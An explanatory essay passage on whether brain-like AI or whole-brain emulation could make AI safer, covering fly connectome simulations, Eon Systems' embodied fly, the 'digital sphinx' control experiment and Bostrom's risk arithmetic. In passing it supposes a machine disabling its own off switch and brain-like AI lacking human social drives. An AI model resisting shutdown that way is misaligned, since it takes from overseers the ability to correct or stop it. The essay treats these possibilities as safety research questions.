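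| Proposal | Safety problem |
|---|---|
| Model the brain's sensory systems, find out what makes them robust, and build it into AI | Robustness |
| Train simulated brains on recordings and behaviour, and put them in simulated bodies | Simulation |
| Build detailed biophysical models from maps of neurons and their activity | Simulation |
| Scale up Bayesian models of human thinking into larger cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance |
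| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification, robustness |
| Infer the brain's loss functions, meaning the goals and rewards it learns from | Specification |
| Use neuroscience methods to examine the inside of AI systems, and the reverse | Assurance |

They identify data as the main bottleneck. The capacity of electrical recordings doubles about every 5.2 years and that of imaging every 1.6 years, while the computation used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over five years, electrical recording capacity would roughly double, imaging capacity would grow about 9-fold, and AI computation would grow somewhere between 64-fold and 1,000-fold. They also say that researchers lack a theory of when copying the brain improves safety, and that neuroscientists and AI safety researchers seldom read each other's work.

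Researchers have since tried versions of several proposals. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained a model of the mouse visual cortex that could predict responses to kinds of images it hadn't seen in training. This advances the first step of the first proposal, but researchers still need to find what makes vision robust and transfer it. Fine-tuning on brain data produced the small average gain in logical accuracy that Xiao and colleagues reported, but that isn't a gain in safety. Centaur, the closest yet to a large model of human thinking, lacks people's limits on memory and speed, so it would be a poor stand-in for a person in a safety test.

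The proposal to examine AI systems from the inside has produced the best results so far. Gurnee and colleagues looked in Claude for a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience that proved useful even though nobody had built the model to resemble a brain. Byrnes has made the most developed attempt to infer the brain's social rewards, but he is still trying to decide what code an engineer should write.

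### Understandable, kind or familiar

People who favour brain-like AI often claim that it would be easier to understand, that it would share human values, and that it would fail in familiar ways. Mineault and colleagues appeal to the last claim when they hope for a "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". But a machine could have any one of these advantages without the others. A human psychopath fails in fairly familiar ways without sharing most people's values, and a chess program can be easy to understand without having any values.

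The first claim is doubtful. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that understanding the brain well enough to build something like it is dramatically easier than understanding it fully. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which an engineer can know without knowing what the network's millions of weights do. A brain-like machine would similarly learn many concepts that nobody had labelled. Its designers would understand its reward function, which is helpful, but they would still have to find out what goals it had learned.

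Whether a brain-like AI would share human values depends on its steering subsystem. Byrnes expects an AI with only the learning subsystem to have motives quite unlike any person's. Copying the human social drives would bring its motives closer to ours, but human values include the ones that Browning's policemen acted on.

A machine would fail in familiar ways only if both its drives and its circumstances resembled those of humans. One with human-like pride and no equals might fail in the recognisable way dictators do, or in a way no person has ever had the opportunity to fail. Removing spite and strengthening curiosity would improve its values but make its failures harder to predict, since nobody has met a mind with that combination. The three advantages can therefore conflict.

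A machine may not need human-like motives to be safe. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that its motives only have to lead to safe behaviour whenever the machine has a real opportunity to do something dangerous. A machine that never considered disabling its own off switch would meet that standard, although no human is like that.

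## Copying a whole brain

Byrnes has to choose which human drives to copy. Copying an entire brain avoids that choice, because it copies whatever makes a person considerate along with everything else. The result would be an emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add the stricter condition that an emulation must produce the behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain. They contrast such an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

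Engineers can reproduce those causes only down to some level of detail, so they can't avoid premise 2 entirely. They need to know which details of a person's brain they can leave out, even if they don't know what makes her kind. Experts disagree about whether copying the neurons is enough or whether an emulation has to include individual molecules.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Emulation usually starts with a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections. Researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The connectome supplies only some of what an emulation needs.

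| What an emulation needs | What it determines | What a connectome supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Which cells can signal to which | Most of it, including the number of synapses between each pair of cells |
| Strength of connections | How much one cell excites or inhibits another | Indirect clues, such as the number of synapses |
| Cell properties | How much input makes a cell fire, and how quickly | The cell's shape, but not its electrical behaviour |
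| Changing connections | Learning and new memories | The connections at one moment, but not the rules by which they change |
| Chemistry | How hormones and other signals alter many cells at once | Very little |
| A body | What the brain senses and what its commands do | At most, the nerves that lead to and from the body |

The small worm *C. elegans* shows how much the missing items matter. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, simulations reproduce only a few of its behaviours, such as zigzag crawling. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't follow the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapses with.

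### What the fly model predicted

Wiring has been more informative in the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons from a connectome of an adult fly's brain. They treated every neuron as the same kind of leaky spiking unit that engineers use in neuromorphic chips, and set the strength of each connection by a simple rule:

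strength of the connection from cell j to cell i = ± 0.275 millivolts × number of synapses from j to i

The sign is positive if cell j excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. Software had predicted the sign for each neuron. A resting cell's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire. Because inputs leak away, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts at its peak, so it takes about 160 such inputs arriving together to make the cell fire. The researchers tuned only the 0.275 figure, using a known feeding response, and took the other settings from earlier work.

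When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis) fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. This is good evidence that the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The model also predicted a difference that synapse counts alone would not have revealed. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group strongly activated the cell, apparently because the second group also excites cells that inhibit the grooming cell. Recordings from live flies confirmed the difference.

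Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test were correct. Most were yes-or-no predictions about the feeding and grooming circuits, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to feed. The figure doesn't measure how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces.

One experiment accounted for 106 of the 164 predictions. In it, the researchers activated one type of cell at a time in live flies and watched whether the proboscis moved.

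| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. But few cell types move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right about 92 of the 106, or 87%. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct. Excluding this experiment, its overall accuracy was 84%.

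Some of the model's mistakes match gaps in the table of what an emulation needs. A cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting a cell that holds the response back. In the model, every cell is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out.

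### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly controlled by a simulated brain. According to Futurism, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The 2024 brain model's predictions were 95% accurate in the proboscis experiment, but an account of the project on Human Progress gives that figure for motor behaviour in general.

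The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published code for the brain, which came from the 2024 work, but not the new code connecting it to the body. It also contrasted Eon's approach with projects that rely on reinforcement learning. However, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the pieces and train the fly to walk.

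Eon Systems was more cautious in its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say this was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Mineault and colleagues use "embodied digital twin" for a simulation that researchers fit mainly to an animal's behaviour and recorded brain activity, rather than build up from its anatomy. Such a twin may be useful, but it doesn't have to work for the same reasons as the animal.

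### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues presented a "digital sphinx", which combined the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* with a simulated fly's body. The sphinx could walk, even though worms have no legs and *C. elegans* has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. This showed that a simulated fly's walking is little evidence that its brain has been copied accurately.

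The researchers built the sphinx in three steps:

1. They fed the readings of 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, mixing the signals at random.
2. They let the signals spread through the worm's wiring, which they left unchanged throughout.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate artificial network, which turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The network earned reward for matching the movements of real flies.

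The sphinx walked very much like a fly. All the learning took place in the added network, which only needed sufficiently rich activity from the worm's neurons. Brunton and her colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

Good behaviour is evidence of a faithful copy only if an unfaithful copy would be less likely to produce it. Suppose that, after enough training, a simulated fly has a 95% chance of walking well whether it has an accurate fly brain or a worm's brain. By Bayes' rule, seeing it walk well would not change the odds that its brain is accurate. Watching for longer wouldn't help either if the fly would walk equally well with both brains.

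A better test is to shuffle the wiring and repeat all the training. If the shuffled fly walks as well as the original, the wiring didn't explain the walking. Shuffling the connections had made a large difference in the bodiless model built by Shiu and colleagues. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its fly was any more accurate than a random network. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argues that testers also have to check whether the simulated neurons show the patterns that biologists have recorded in flies.

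The problem returned on a larger scale later in the year, after Janelia released a connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system. The connectome includes about 166,000 neurons, some 33,000 of them in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. People soon posted videos on social media of the fly's brain playing the games Doom and Beat Saber, or controlling a robot.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code behind these demonstrations. Most of those he could check didn't complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said the fly had been trained too much on one song, couldn't play others, and hardly used what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or changed the connectome's own weights by backpropagation. Mineault concludes that nobody has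 uploaded a fly.

He does think the nerve cord could transform these simulations, because it carries the brain's commands toward the muscles, and earlier brain maps lacked that route. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes another 2026 map, which traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map suggests that local circuits share control of behaviour with the brain, so even a perfect copy of the brain alone might be missing part of what controls the fly.

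### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and they have manually corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of its neurons. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres. One plans to image that volume in five years with two electron microscopes, and Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 microscopes.

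Recording the brain's activity is harder still. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons near the surface of a living mouse's brain, but only at about two images a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Light scatters too much to show single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record every neuron in a mouse at useful speeds. Researchers would instead have to work out from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then apply those rules to the mouse.

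According to The Decoder, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. It might well produce a simulated mouse that runs around by then, but the sphinx shows why this wouldn't be enough. A faithful copy would require a connectome and rules for predicting activity, and nobody has either. In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, Collins (2018) argued more modestly that emulating even an insect could realistically take up to 20 years.

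The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain. The images take up 1.4 million gigabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells, and people had fully corrected 104 of them when the researchers released the map. Correcting one neuron took over 3.5 hours. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

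Better software should reduce this greatly. The cost of mapping a neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But at $100 each, mapping every neuron in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's.

A lack of data is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. In 2021 Japanese researchers reported a simulation with 68 billion neurons, about as many as a human cerebellum contains. They connected the neurons according to general anatomical rules, so the simulation did not copy any particular person's cerebellum.

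### What a perfect copy would anchor

If engineers overcame all these problems and perfectly copied one of the physicians who answered 95% to the medical-test problem, the copy would also answer 95%. It would keep her medical knowledge, her affection for her children, and any prejudice she has about her patients. It would be an excellent guide to what she thinks, but no better than she is at judging what is true or right.

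Running the copy faster or taking a vote among a thousand copies wouldn't correct its errors, because every copy would have the same blind spot, like the copies of Hugh in HCH.

The original woman would be a poorer guide to a copy that ran faster than she did. At 1,000 times normal speed, the copy would live through about 82 years in a month. People can change a great deal in that time, and nobody has observed how a person changes after decades of working with slow-moving humans and faster copies of herself. Christiano's proposal to define an AI's goals by the conclusions of an idealised thinker raises the same question, but an emulation would be acting in the world while its values changed.

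The owners of a copied brain could also edit it. They might remove its tiredness or strengthen its patience, and restore a saved version if the result was bad. But an edit can have effects that don't appear in a short test. Owners might also prefer copies that never object to orders. If they run more copies of the most obedient and hard-working minds, those minds will soon outnumber the rest, and the population could drift away from ordinary human values even if every original was a decent person.

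### Emulation as a safety strategy

People who favour emulation argue that it would let us begin with a mind we already understand. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that machines with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Engineers could choose someone with a long record of honesty and good judgement, which a new kind of AI would lack. They could also test the copy in many simulated situations before giving it any power. If the copy of a good safety researcher proved trustworthy, more copies could do years of work in days.

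A human emulation might also be harder to improve quickly than a designed AI, because nobody would understand its billions of connections well enough to rewrite them. That could give institutions more time to adapt. However, a fast mind with thousands of copies might have no equals to keep it in check.

Testing and editing also raise a moral problem. If the copy has experiences, pausing it, deleting failed versions and changing its desires without consent may be serious wrongs. Most people would consider it monstrous to do these things to a human being, but they are also the measures that would make an emulation easiest to control.

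In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry, that research aimed at emulation might produce brain-like AI first. Engineers could work out the cortex's general learning method long before anyone could scan and copy a whole brain. The result could be the machine Byrnes warns about, which has the brain's learning subsystem but not its social drives. Bostrom thought such a machine might be more dangerous than an AI designed without reference to the brain.

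He also pointed out that emulation wouldn't remove the danger from other kinds of AI, because someone would probably build one later. Emulation therefore adds a first dangerous period before the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AI directly carries a 20% risk of disaster. If emulation comes first, suppose it carries a 5% risk, and that help from emulated researchers then halves the later risk to 10%. The total is:

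1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

On these numbers, emulation is worth pursuing. But suppose there is a probability q that the research leads to brain-like AI first, and that this carries a 30% risk. The total becomes:

(1 − q) × 14.5% + q × 30%

This is below 20% only if q is less than about 35%. The case for emulation therefore depends on how likely the research is to stop halfway, as well as on how safe a finished emulation would be.

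Nobody can record all the activity in a large brain, so researchers who want to copy one have to learn how its structure produces activity. Some of that knowledge is what a builder of brain-like AI would want. Supporters could reply that they would fund better scanning, not theories of how the brain learns, but that would help only if a scan were enough without this knowledge.

Emulation research may add less to this danger now than Bostrom feared, because recent AI has advanced with little help from neuroscience. But the same progress weakens the main argument for emulation, which depends on human copies arriving before very powerful AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) warns against judging the field's future only by its slow progress so far, but agrees that useful emulations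 are not imminent. Unless scanning improves extraordinarily fast or AI development slows, a human emulation will probably come too late to help with the first very powerful AI systems.
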